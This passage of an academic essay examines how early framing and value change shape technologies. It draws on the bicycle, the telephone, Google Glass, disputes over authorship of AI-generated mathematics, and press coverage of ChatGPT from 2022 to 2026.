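Experience and power affect each other when the staff decide whether to object. Rosenberger quotes Verbeek's argument that technologies help shape the issues around which publics form. If the handler blames herself for working slowly, she has no complaint to take to anyone. If she and her colleagues compare the drafts they have had to correct, they may recognise a common problem and ask the company to end the weekly report. Mediation theory can help explain whether they make that request, but whether the company has to grant it depends on the law, their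 contracts and what the staff can do if it refuses.

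## Why early framing might fix a technology's course

The managers of the insurance company chose an AI assistant before most of their staff had used one. They had to rely on what suppliers, consultants and journalists told them, and the word "assistant" itself suggests who should use such a program and for what. If enough buyers decide this way, the first popular description of a technology could affect which version of it everyone ends up with. Several groups of scholars have made similar arguments, using concepts that are easy to confuse.

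### Frames, closure and expectations

A frame describes something in a way that emphasizes some of its features and suggests how to use or judge it. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) uses communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, in which to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...". A reader can find such a frame in a newspaper or an advertisement.

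Interpretive flexibility and closure apply to the technology itself as well as to the words used for it. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that a new device has no single best design. Groups that understand a device differently also see different problems in it and favour different versions of it. Closure comes when one understanding and one design become standard. It is a matter of degree, and it requires only that the relevant groups believe the original problem has been solved, whether or not it has.

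In 1994 the information systems researchers Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash used the term "technological frames" for the assumptions that people in an organisation hold about a technology. They observed a large consulting firm as it introduced Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. The technical staff saw it as a way for people to work together, but many of the consultants saw it as another personal program, like email or a spreadsheet, and shared little. Unlike Entman's frames, which are in texts, these are in people's heads, so researchers have to find them through interviews and observation.

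The sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and others developed, studies claims about the future. Its main idea, as Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen explain in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), is that expectations are "performative", meaning that they change what people do now. If investors expect a new kind of battery to succeed, they fund it and engineers work on it, which makes success more likely. Disappointment can likewise lead investors to stop funding it. The consulting firm Gartner sells a well-known "hype cycle", in which excitement gives way to disillusionment and then to steady usefulness, but Vicsek and colleagues note that researchers have criticised it as a folk theory because real expectations can rise and fall several times.

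*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) summarises a sociotechnical imaginary as a collective vision of a desirable future that science and technology will bring, tied to ideas of public purpose and social order. The concept, introduced by Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, is broader than an expectation about one product. Their first example was nuclear power. The US government presented itself mainly as the regulator that would contain a dangerous force, while the South Korean government presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Institutions support such an imaginary, and it can outlast any particular reactor.

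In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The dilemma exists whether or not the way people describe a technology has any effect, but such an effect would make it worse, because people settle on a description when they know least about the technology.

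### The argument in four steps

Put together, these ideas suggest the following argument:

1. Early on, several frames compete, and one comes to dominate.
2. Frames change what people believe about a technology and how they use it.
3. Beliefs and uses steer investment, design and law.
4. Those commitments are costly to reverse.
5. Therefore early framing sets the technology's course.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, which support a claim about whichever frame dominates while people are making expensive commitments. That may not be the first frame anyone proposed. "Sets the course" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a different frame would certainly have led to a different technology, or only that it would have changed the odds. The weaker claim is much more plausible and would still matter a great deal.

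The effect can also weaken at each step. Vicsek and colleagues point out that audiences rarely adopt a news frame unchanged, because their education, values and experience affect how they interpret it. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of whether they thought AI good for humanity. People therefore already have attitudes when they meet a frame. Of those whom a headline does persuade, only some will act differently, and a company or a parliament may not notice the change. If the effect shrank at every step, early framing would hardly matter. The premise about costly commitments matters because it describes how a small effect could grow.

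### Two designs and their buyers

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how small early events can determine which of two technologies prevails if each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Economists call this condition increasing returns. A simplified version of Arthur's model gives an idea of how much effect a frame might have.

Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. Each buyer is equally likely to prefer A or B. She values her preferred design at 10 points and the other at 6. Every earlier buyer of a design adds one point to its value, because wider use brings more spare parts, repair shops and people who can explain it.

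At first, each buyer chooses the design she prefers. But once A is five buyers ahead, someone who prefers B does better with A. With ten earlier buyers of A and five of B, for example, A is worth 6 + 10 = 16 points to her and B is worth 10 + 5 = 15. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead keeps growing. The same would happen if B got five ahead. When the two start level, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the first to get five ahead.

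Suppose that favourable early publicity brings A three extra buyers before the rest arrive. A then needs a net gain of two more buyers to win, and B needs a net gain of eight. A head start of *h* buyers gives A a (5 + *h*)/10 chance of winning, so three buyers raise it from 50 to 80 per cent. A few early buyers can therefore greatly affect the outcome in a market that might later include millions of people.

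Belief can have the same effect without any head start. Suppose buyers care how many people will own each design next year, and the newspapers convince them that A will be six owners ahead. Even those who prefer B will then choose A, because A is worth 6 + 6 = 12 points to them and B is worth 10, so their belief in the forecast makes it come true.

Reversal is then difficult. Suppose 200 other people own A and 20 own B. An owner of A who always preferred B gets 206 points from A and would get 30 from B. She won't switch alone, even if switching is free. The maker of B would have to improve it by more than 176 points or persuade many owners to switch together.

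Standards and sunk costs add to this. When training courses, suppliers' contracts and safety rules all specify A, a company that wants to sell B has to change them or work around them. A factory that makes A is already paid for, so its owner can keep selling A for little more than the cost of labour and materials. A new rival also has to charge enough to pay for a new factory.

The result depends on every additional buyer adding value. If the benefit stopped at three points, A would never be worth more than 9 to someone who preferred B, and both designs would survive. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have also questioned the best-known stories of people stuck with an inferior design, arguing that if a better one exists, somebody can make money by helping customers switch. Researchers therefore have to check whether commitments are hard to reverse for each technology.

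### The bicycle

The leading bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat almost directly above a very large front wheel. Pinch and Bijker argue that it was really two machines, a "macho machine" to athletic young men and an unsafe one to others, because a stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars. Each meaning led to its own designs. Makers who had the athletes in mind built even higher front wheels, while those who worried about falls lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back. Women were a separate group, since respectable opinion held that they should not ride. In 1885 a magazine columnist told a young woman that cycling was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church.

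The air tyre also meant different things to different people. Its promoters, including John Dunlop, offered it as a cure for vibration, which troubled riders of low bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem. Many engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads, and people in the street laughed at it. One report on a cycle show predicted that its looks alone would keep it out of general use. Then racers fitted air tyres to low bicycles and beat everyone else, and soon every serious racer used them. The sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go fast, not as a cure for vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem.

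They also describe rhetorical closure, in which someone announces that a problem no longer exists. An advertisement for the Facile bicycle promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The maker tried this, but the advertisement is not evidence that it worked, and the Facile did not become the standard bicycle.

By 1896 the safety bicycle, a low machine with air tyres, was becoming the standard. Most bicycles still have two wheels of similar size, a chain and air tyres. Mountain bikes made people reconsider what a bicycle is for but kept all three features. The case supports the idea that what people think a device is for affects its design, and that a settled design can last a long time.

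The bicycle's history does not support the idea that the first frame sets a technology's course. The athletes' view of the bicycle was early and prominent, yet their machine disappeared. Early ridicule did not stop the air tyre either. If a frame set the bicycle's course, it was the emphasis on speed, which prevailed while the design was settling.

### The telephone

Early promoters in the American telephone industry thought of the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it in the same way, according to the sociologist Claude Fischer's *Gardez le contact!* (1990), the French version of a 1988 article. A University of Houston summary of Fischer's work reports that advertisements recommended the telephone for news, grocery orders and urgent messages, while companies complained about frivolous calls.

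Customers used the telephone to chat anyway. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed telephone use and classed 30 per cent of calls as "idle gossip", with an average length of seven and a half minutes. Women were especially keen users. The bookseller Powell's, in its synopsis of Fischer's later book, says the industry first discouraged them and later courted them. Companies did not begin to sell the telephone as a way to stay close to family and friends until the 1920s. Fischer concludes that consumers alone made it a sociable instrument, despite the industry's resistance.

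The telephone's history is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument. A single frame dominated, the companies that owned the wires promoted it for decades, and users still overturned it. They could do so partly because they needed no new equipment. The poles, wires and exchanges, which were expensive to replace, could carry gossip as well as orders for flour. A cyclist who wanted a safe bicycle, by contrast, needed somebody to build one. Frames should therefore have more lasting effects when they lead to different hardware than when they only encourage different uses of the same hardware. A chatbot is closer to the telephone, since people can ask for a contract or for comfort in the same window.

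*Disciplining Telephone Users*, a conference paper, argues by contrast that companies taught people how to behave on the telephone through advertising, printed instructions and corrections by operators, and that these efforts "largely succeeded". By the 1920s Americans answered promptly and followed a script when they spoke. Both accounts can be true if the industry influenced how people talked but failed to determine what they talked about. A historian who looks only at the purpose of calls would miss this part of the frame's effect.

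Some early decisions did fix the industry's course, but they were business agreements rather than descriptions of the technology. In 1879 Western Union, the telegraph giant, and the owners of Alexander Graham Bell's patents agreed that Western Union would keep to telegraphy and Bell's side to telephony. Hochfelder (2011), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, writes that historians usually date Western Union's decline and Bell's rise from this contract. The agreement presumably reflected what the parties believed about the two technologies, but it held because it was a contract and Bell's patents kept others out.

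### Whether frames follow capability and price

The main rival explanation is that people frame a technology according to what it can do and what it costs. On this view, when either changes, people invest differently and talk about the technology differently, so framing correlates with the technology's course without causing it.

The bicycle gives this explanation some support. On a high-wheeler, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the rider one wheel circumference. A wheel 60 inches across, about the largest that Scientific American (1973) mentions, covers a little under 16 feet per turn. A modern bicycle covers 16 feet or more on much smaller wheels, because a chain connects a large sprocket to a small one. Once chains worked well, nobody needed to sit so high to go fast, regardless of how they viewed the athletic young men who rode high-wheelers.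 However, the low, chain-driven Bicyclette that Harry Lawson designed in 1879 was a commercial failure, so the chain alone was not enough. It may have failed because low bicycles shook badly before air tyres were introduced, which would also support the capability explanation.

However, a capability counts in a technology's favour only if people accept the test that demonstrates it. The air tyre proved its speed on a racetrack, but Pinch and Bijker observe that people could have denied that speed mattered most or that a track was a fair test of riding on ordinary roads. A frame can influence which test people treat as decisive. The device then passes or fails because of what it can do, so neither framing nor capability fully explains the outcome in such cases.

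Price may explain much of why the telephone was first framed as a business tool. *Telephomania* (John, 2005) recounts that Gardiner Hubbard, one of the industry's founders, told American Bell in 1884 that its rates were too high and that it was making too much money. Few families would pay a lot to chat, so it made sense to advertise to firms. Competition made telephones cheaper after Bell's second basic patent expired in 1894, but companies didn't start promoting them for conversation until the 1920s. This delay suggests that the business frame outlived the conditions that had produced it.

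The rival explanation is still plausible, because managers had a financial reason to dislike long chats where subscribers paid a flat fee. A seven-minute chat occupied a line and an operator's equipment but earned nothing extra. Historians could test this explanation by comparing cities that charged a flat fee with cities that charged for each call. If managers discouraged gossip just as much where it earned them money, their idea of the telephone was probably the reason.

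Other comparisons could separate the two explanations more generally:

| Situation | If early framing sets the course | If frames follow capability and price |
|---|---|---|
| A frame and a design both change | The frame changes first, and designers or investors refer to it | The frame changes after the device improves or gets cheaper |
| Two countries have the same device at the same price but describe it differently | Their uses, laws or designs diverge and stay apart | Their uses, laws and designs become alike |
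| The device improves greatly but the old frame remains | Money and use follow the old frame for some time | Money and use shift quickly |

Timing alone is weak evidence that a framing changed a technology, because people often describe an improvement before they can buy it. For example, an engineer who knows that a cheaper model is coming may change the advertising first. Comparing countries helps, provided they do not also differ in wealth or existing law. The best way to find out whether frames affect belief and use is to give people different descriptions at random, but such an experiment cannot show what happens to an industry over twenty years.

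Both explanations may also overlook who gets to describe the technology. Vicsek and colleagues note that the press and policymakers influence each other, and that companies and public bodies supply journalists with much of their material. A firm that has already invested in one design has good reason to promote a frame that suits it. The frame would then come before the law and the sales, as in the four-step argument, but the firm's investment would have driven all three. *The Social Construction of Technology* (Klein and Kleinman, 2002), which criticises Pinch and Bijker's approach, proposes adding concepts from political economy and the sociology of organisations to explain such structural influences. This proposal resembles Feenberg's complaint about mediation theory.

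### Expectations and first use

Framing connects most directly with mediation theory when a person first meets a device. As Kudina found with Google's smart glasses, people begin to interpret a technology before they touch it, and much of the information they have at that point comes from the frame. It suggests what to try first, what to count as a fault and what to ignore. Someone who has heard that a chatbot is a kind of search engine will probably type a few keywords and judge the answer by its accuracy, while someone who has heard that it is a companion may tell it about her day and judge whether it seems to care.

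Mediation theory thus explains how a frame could affect use, and also why the effect might wear off, since the device shapes experience too. A telegram's reader interprets words on paper, which Ihde calls a hermeneutic relation. A telephone caller hears her sister laugh or hesitate and attends to her sister, not to the receiver, which is closer to what he calls embodiment. People's experience of the telephone therefore did not fit the frame of a better telegraph. Advertisers could recommend brevity, but the telephone carried tone of voice, which the telegraph had left out, and this encouraged people to keep talking.

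If this is right, a frame should last longest when use cannot correct it. The frame may keep people from using the device at all. A woman who never rode a bicycle because everyone told her not to could not discover that she could ride well. Or the device may give no sign that the frame is wrong. A person who thinks of a chatbot as an expert, and gets plausible answers from it, may use it daily for a year without learning how often it misleads her.

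## How a technology changes the values used to judge it

A woman who asks a chatbot for expert advice every day may gradually change her idea of a good expert. She gets used to instant, patient answers, and a doctor who says "I don't know yet, come back on Thursday" starts to seem second-rate. The chatbot has then influenced the standard she uses to judge doctors and would use to judge the chatbot itself.

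Kudina uses the term value dynamism for cases in which a technology helps change the values people use to judge it. Mediation theorists had already argued that technologies affect moral decisions, as when an ultrasound scan leaves expectant parents with a choice about further tests. Kudina adds that technologies affect the values behind such decisions. A new device may lead people to reaffirm a value, give it more or less weight, challenge its usual definition or find a new meaning in it. One of Kudina's examples is the glass office door, which leads colleagues to expect openness from one another and value privacy less. Staff behind the glass also learn to monitor their own behaviour.

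### Judging early and judging late

Value dynamism makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. In the original dilemma, people lack early knowledge of a technology's effects, so a good enough forecast would solve the problem. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) argue that people also don't know how the technology will affect the values they will later use to judge it. By the time they find out, the technology is harder to steer.

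Suppose a firm in 1998 is deciding whether to give its staff phones that receive email, and knows that in twenty years most staff will answer messages at ten in the evening. Staff in 1998 would call that an intrusion, but staff in 2018 might find it normal and think a colleague who never replies after six a little rude. The firm could know every effect of the phones and still not know which group is right. Waiting until 2018 would not settle the question, because by then using the phones would have partly shaped the staff's opinion of them.

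### Scenarios, experiments and first encounters

The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues respond to this problem with stories about the future, called technomoral scenarios. The writer of a scenario describes the values people hold now, introduces the new technology, and works out which values it would unsettle, who would object and how the argument might end. Such stories help people notice that their standards have changed before and could change again. But a skilled writer could make the opposite ending just as convincing, and Kudina and Verbeek consider the method too speculative to be reliable.

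Ibo van de Poel, also a philosopher of technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He argues that since nobody can know all the effects beforehand, the people in charge should start small, monitor what happens, get consent from those affected and be able to stop. Kudina and Verbeek object that this approach gives up on anticipating what comes later. Another weakness is that the experimenters need a standard for when to stop, and the technology can change that standard. If the firm had tried the phones in one department for two years, and the staff there had stopped minding late messages, the trial would have looked like a success in a survey at the end. The firm could guard against this by deciding in advance how many late messages were too many, and by giving the same survey to a department without phones.

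Kudina and Verbeek study what people say about a technology when they first encounter it, even if only in a video. A familiar word such as "privacy" may then stop being clear, and people have to explain what they mean by it. Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making", and claim only a modest kind of anticipation for their method. It starts from evidence, which scenarios often don't, but researchers can't use it to anticipate as far ahead. Unlike van de Poel's rules, it doesn't protect anyone while the research is going on. Researchers can combine the three approaches, since knowing which meanings of privacy people are arguing about can help them write better scenarios and surveys.

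### Privacy and Google Glass

Google's smart glasses suited this method because they were past the idea stage but not yet an ordinary product. A working device existed, with a camera and a small display, and the public had heard a lot about it, but few people owned one. Google could still have changed or dropped the design with little effect on anyone else.

The company had also told people what to think of the glasses. It advertised them as a way to film, get directions and look things up without taking out a phone. In 2014 it gave early users a list of dos and don'ts, telling them to ask permission before filming people and not to be "creepy or rude", or a "Glasshole". This advice made privacy a question of the wearer's manners, but good manners could not settle whether anyone should wear a camera on their face.

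Kudina and Verbeek studied 96 comments, fewer than one in twenty of those under the satirical YouTube video about how not to be a Glasshole. They counted an idea as a theme only if it occurred at least ten times. They concluded that the commenters were working out several distinct meanings of privacy rather than simply applying one fixed idea of it to a new gadget.

Such distinctions matter because a designer who knows only that people are "worried about privacy" does not know what to build. For example, a customer in a café might notice that the man at the next table is wearing the glasses. She may object to his filming her without asking. She may not much mind being filmed, but dislike being unable to tell whether he is recording or only looking. Or she may worry that a silly remark they would both have forgotten will still be on a server next year. She could describe all of these as privacy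 concerns, but a rule requiring consent would not help her tell whether he is recording, and a bright recording light would not keep her remark from being stored.

The study is good evidence that people had begun to argue about what privacy means before most of them had touched the device, but much weaker evidence of where that argument was going. The commenters chose to watch the video and comment on it, so they were probably more amused or more annoyed than the general public. Most were anticipating life with the glasses, and a month of wearing them, or of working beside someone who did, might have changed their minds. Nobody later checked whether the meanings had lasted, and the obvious opportunity to do so disappeared when Google stopped selling that version in early 2015.

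The ten-instance rule keeps out jokes and one-off remarks, but it would also keep out a new meaning that only five people had thought of, and new meanings presumably start with a few people. The video made fun of rude wearers, so it had already framed the glasses as a problem of behaviour. The comments therefore cannot show how much of the discussion was due to the device and how much to the joke. It is hard to say which meanings were new without a baseline, such as comments on an admiring review of the same glasses or old arguments about the first phones with cameras.

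### Who is the author of a proof?

Authorship in mathematics is a better-documented example of a value under pressure from technology. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) explains that, by long custom, a paper's authors understand its argument, have checked it themselves, take full responsibility for it and get the credit. As long as the same people did all the work, nobody had to decide which part of it made them authors. But AI systems can now produce arguments that the person who requested them cannot understand, check or take responsibility for.

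In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. When a writer for the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company deserved the credit, according to the blog's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

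In June, Jim Portegies and fifteen colleagues issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which more than 4,400 people have signed. It reserves both credit and responsibility for humans, arguing that AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the human labour behind a result. The following month, OpenAI released ten more results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness but argues that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they were produced.

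Under the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science, neither an AI system nor a company could be an author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the rules, which require every author to be an identifiable human being and do not currently permit collective authorship.

One argument for such rules is that a program cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, as Pennock (2026) concludes in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. The argument is sound if an author has to be responsible for the work. But OpenAI proposes to separate authorship from responsibility by answering for a proof that it does not credit to any person. A reader of Silicon Reckoner similarly suggested listing an AI system as co-author while the human authors answer for everything.

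The mathematician Timothy Gowers took part in the workshop that led to the Declaration but had not signed it by the end of July. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI system that reads the literature, picks problems, solves them and writes its solutions in a form a computer can check. He argues that a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. He may be right about credit, but responsibility is harder to remove, because the computer checks a proof of the statement someone entered. Portegies and colleagues point out that errors can arise in the translation between that statement and the one mathematicians had in mind. Somebody also has to make sure that the paper cites the earlier work it depends on.

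Michael Harris, who helped write the Declaration, thinks argument alone cannot settle the dispute. In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, he writes that an "author" is a social convention and that decisions about it are political. Particle physicists had to make such decisions when their detectors became too big for any one group to run. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers, and that the engineers would join them on the first one. By 1994 a team at Fermilab, near Chicago, required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Harris is right that no proof could show twelve hours to be the correct number. But a convention can still misinform people, as a rule would if it led readers to think a person had found an argument that a machine had found.

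The particle physicists also provide an older example of value dynamism, because working with large detectors changed what they meant by an author. In mathematics, the dispute has so far led people to state their values more than to change them. The working group wrote down five values it wanted to preserve, and *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians about what AI companies should do with their results.

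Some mathematicians want new standards. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect their profession to move away from an "ownership culture", in which being first and having a long list of papers matter most, and towards understanding, judgement and the ability to explain. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when hiring. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract from a paper's credit everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The remaining credit might be for the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Awkwardly, a paper's credit would then depend on which models companies had released by the time someone assessed it.

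### A new value or a new application?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that any value has changed. OpenAI and the Declaration's supporters both want attribution to reflect honestly how a proof came about. The supporters want readers to know how much human work went into it, and the two sides disagree about who earned the credit. The customer in the café may always have wanted some control over who observes her, and the glasses gave her a new reason to ask for it.

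Defenders of value dynamism could reply that a value consists only of how people interpret it in particular situations, so every new application changes it a little. But if every application changes the value, the term "value dynamism" no longer distinguishes the arrival of Google Glass from that of one more security camera on a bus.

Cases in which the technology plays no part are a better test of whether a standard has changed or an old one is being applied to a new fact. If the café customer starts to mind strangers staring at her with their bare eyes, and never minded before, her standard has changed. If she objects only to cameras, she has probably applied an old standard to a new fact. For authorship, researchers could show hiring committees the careers of two imaginary mathematicians from the 1990s. One proved a difficult theorem first but explained it badly, and the other made a whole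 field understandable but proved little. If committees preferred the first career in 2020 and the second in 2030, their view of work done without AI would have changed.

Guo's proposal comes close to meeting this test, since it would reduce the credit for a proof that somebody wrote entirely by hand. The sceptic can answer that mathematicians always rewarded what was hard to do, and that different things are hard now. Past practice cannot show who is right. Until recently, no machine could do routine work, so mathematicians never had to choose between rewarding the work and rewarding only the part that needed a person. Now that AI can do such work, they have to choose. It seems fair to say that the value itself changes here, because it becomes more definite, although this is a smaller change than the phrase "new meaning" suggests.

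Disclosure figures don't show whether mathematicians' idea of authorship has changed. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution. The rise could mean that more mathematicians used AI, that more of them admitted it, or both. Either way, it is equally consistent with an old rule about acknowledging help and a new idea of what an author is. Opinion is divided even among supporters of the Leiden Declaration. Geordie Williamson signed it but commented that allowing only human authors was already unrealistic.

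### Calling a change a loss

Portegies and colleagues warn that automation may cause mathematicians to permanently lose broader understanding of their field. If that happened, and mathematicians in 2050 cared only about having correct results, they would have lost nothing by their own standards. Verbeek holds that critics cannot step outside the technologies that have shaped them, so it is not obvious what would entitle anyone to call these mathematicians wrong.

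Value dynamism describes how values change, so it cannot by itself establish whether a new standard is better than the old one. A mediation theorist who wants to call a change a loss also needs a standard for judging it, and has to defend that standard like anyone else.

People rarely change all their values at once, so they can often judge a change by the values they keep. The mathematicians of 2050 would presumably still want to apply their theorems, notice when they had asked a computer the wrong question, and find new problems worth solving. If they did these things worse because nobody understood the proofs, they could recognise the loss by standards they still held. If they did them just as well, the lack of understanding would be a loss only if understanding is valuable for its own sake. Many people believe it is, but the successes of applied mathematics could not prove them right.

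Some changes in values deserve more suspicion because they remove the means of reconsidering them. A mathematician who has learned to follow long proofs can decide that learning it was a waste of time, but someone who never learned can't make the comparison. If the profession stopped teaching the skill, no later mathematician could make it, and their contentment would be poor evidence that dropping the skill was the right choice.

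András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, admits to fearing for mathematicians' jobs but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people often confuse such fears with the purpose of mathematics. Juhász wants to preserve the human ability to understand and explore the subject, and sees no point in keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. A professor who loses prestige because a machine solved a problem first suffers a real loss, but not necessarily one for mathematics. Losses to mathematicians and losses to mathematics are hard to separate in practice, since students may be less willing to spend years learning to understand proofs if no job or recognition follows.

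In many areas people have no dated record of what they valued, as mathematicians do, so a change in their values may be harder to see. Stefania Matei (2024) applies mediation theory to generative AI and collective memory, and writes of "mnemotechnic values", roughly the values involved in the techniques by which people remember together. Suppose a town museum has no photograph of a 1911 dock strike and uses an image generator to make one. The picture is more vivid than the wages book in the next case, and visitors look at it for longer. After some years they may expect every exhibit to be as vivid, and a faded photograph of a real striker, half hidden behind a cart, may seem inadequate by comparison.

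The sceptic's point applies here too, since museums have long used paintings and models, and visitors may be applying an old liking for vivid pictures. The value would have changed if visitors no longer cared whether an image could be traced to someone who was there. The curators could test this by showing the generated picture to some visitors with a clear label and to others without one, then asking both groups which exhibits they would trust as evidence of what happened. They would have to do it fairly soon, while some visitors still remembered the museum without the picture.

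## How generative AI was framed from 2022 to 2026

Museum visitors who see an AI-generated picture usually have some idea of AI already, often from films or newspapers. Writers and engineers had been describing thinking machines for decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone who argues that early framing set the course of generative AI therefore needs to specify which period they mean by "early".

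### Images of AI before ChatGPT

Most familiar pictures of AI are old. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) cites research that traces the idea of machines outdoing people to AI experts of the early 1950s. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) recalls that in 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions, drew intimate replies from them. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, *Expert views about missing AI narratives* urged readers to question the dominant stories about AI, including those from science fiction and governments.

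Newspapers had also been writing about AI for years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews studies that found a steep rise in coverage around 2014 to 2016, most of it favourable. In the six months before ChatGPT, image generators were the novelty. More than a fifth of the sentences that described AI in human terms were about what AI "thinks" some celebrity will look like at 50 or 60.

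For the argument about framing, "early" means before people make commitments that are hard to reverse. The first months of ChatGPT were early in this sense for chatbots, since few companies or schools had arranged any work around them, but late for AI in general. A frame that was common in 2023 may therefore be much older than ChatGPT. For example, Ryazanov and colleagues found that about 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) both before and after ChatGPT's launch.

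### "Ask me anything"

Meta released BlenderBot, a public chatbot built on a language model, in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it gave wrong answers and Meta shut it down. ChatGPT also made up information, and at first it could not look anything up. Yet in 2023 its landing page displayed "Ask me anything!" and listed subjects it could help with. The invitation made ChatGPT seem like an expert or an encyclopedia, while the chat window made it seem like a conversation partner. Bareis calls this "strategic ignorance", because OpenAI presented a program that predicts text as a source of knowledge.

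Companies copied the chat window more consistently than the promise. Meta later used almost the same invitation for its next assistant, but Bareis notes that Google's Gemini, IBM's WatsonX and the French company Mistral's Le Chat had more sober pages.

It is hard to tell whether press coverage drove public interest in ChatGPT or followed it. GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* shows coverage rising sharply from 4 December 2022, levelling off, and climbing again from 4 January, while searches took nearly the same path. Unlike Google's smart glasses, ChatGPT was also free to try, so people who read about it could test the description the same day. By February 2023 it had 100 million users.

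The JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream media between January 2022 and July 2025. Coverage peaked in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024.

### Hopeful or alarmed?

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the type of situation it described, such as a warning or a theft. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

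Two readers then checked 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones; the other put the figures at 31 and 67.5 per cent. The earlier sentences more often presented AI as the remedy or were neutral. Some of the new dangers were specific, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but the share of vague threats also roughly doubled.

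Coverage looks more positive over a longer period and in more languages. In *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, Zafar analysed 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage generally moved towards cautious optimism, and its focus shifted from excitement about a novelty to steady attention to education, work and government.

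These findings can both be true, partly because measuring tone is different from measuring danger. Graves-Sandriman found more positive words than negative ones in 240 British articles from 2023, but also far more mentions of concerns than of benefits. A journalist can call a program a breakthrough and then list five ways it might go wrong. The periods studied also matter, since Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting data at the end of May 2023, just after two months of widely reported warnings from AI experts.

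The public's view of ChatGPT differed partly from the press's. *ChatGPT in the public eye* (2024) sorted 368,359 tweets from ChatGPT's early period into five topics, only two of them critical. "Ethics" covered matters that scholars already discussed, such as fairness and transparency, and "Concerns" covered what ChatGPT could generate.

Studies of how the media covered generative AI in higher education show how much the choice of articles affects the result. Sun, Unlu and Johri, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of ChatGPT in Higher Education*, studied 198 American articles published between November 2022 and October 2024. Most were about how institutions were responding. Coverage of new policies and teaching practices was consistently positive, while coverage of college admissions was mostly negative. But a companion paper, *The Narrative Construction of Generative AI Efficacy by the Media*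 (2025), reports that 28 per cent of the articles came from outlets affiliated with universities, which have an incentive to report that their university is coping. The classifier used to measure tone was also tested on very few articles. The researchers labelled only 30 to train and test it, so its accuracy of 89 per cent means that it got eight out of nine test articles right. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) used 71 articles from Canada's Globe and Mail and 20 from The Economist, and found considerable hype.

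### National differences

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* compared newspapers in four countries. British and American coverage was more negative, with stories about lost jobs and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian papers wrote more about technological leadership, growth and social progress. Zafar found a similar pattern, with more positive coverage in South and East Asia and more scepticism about regulation in Western media.

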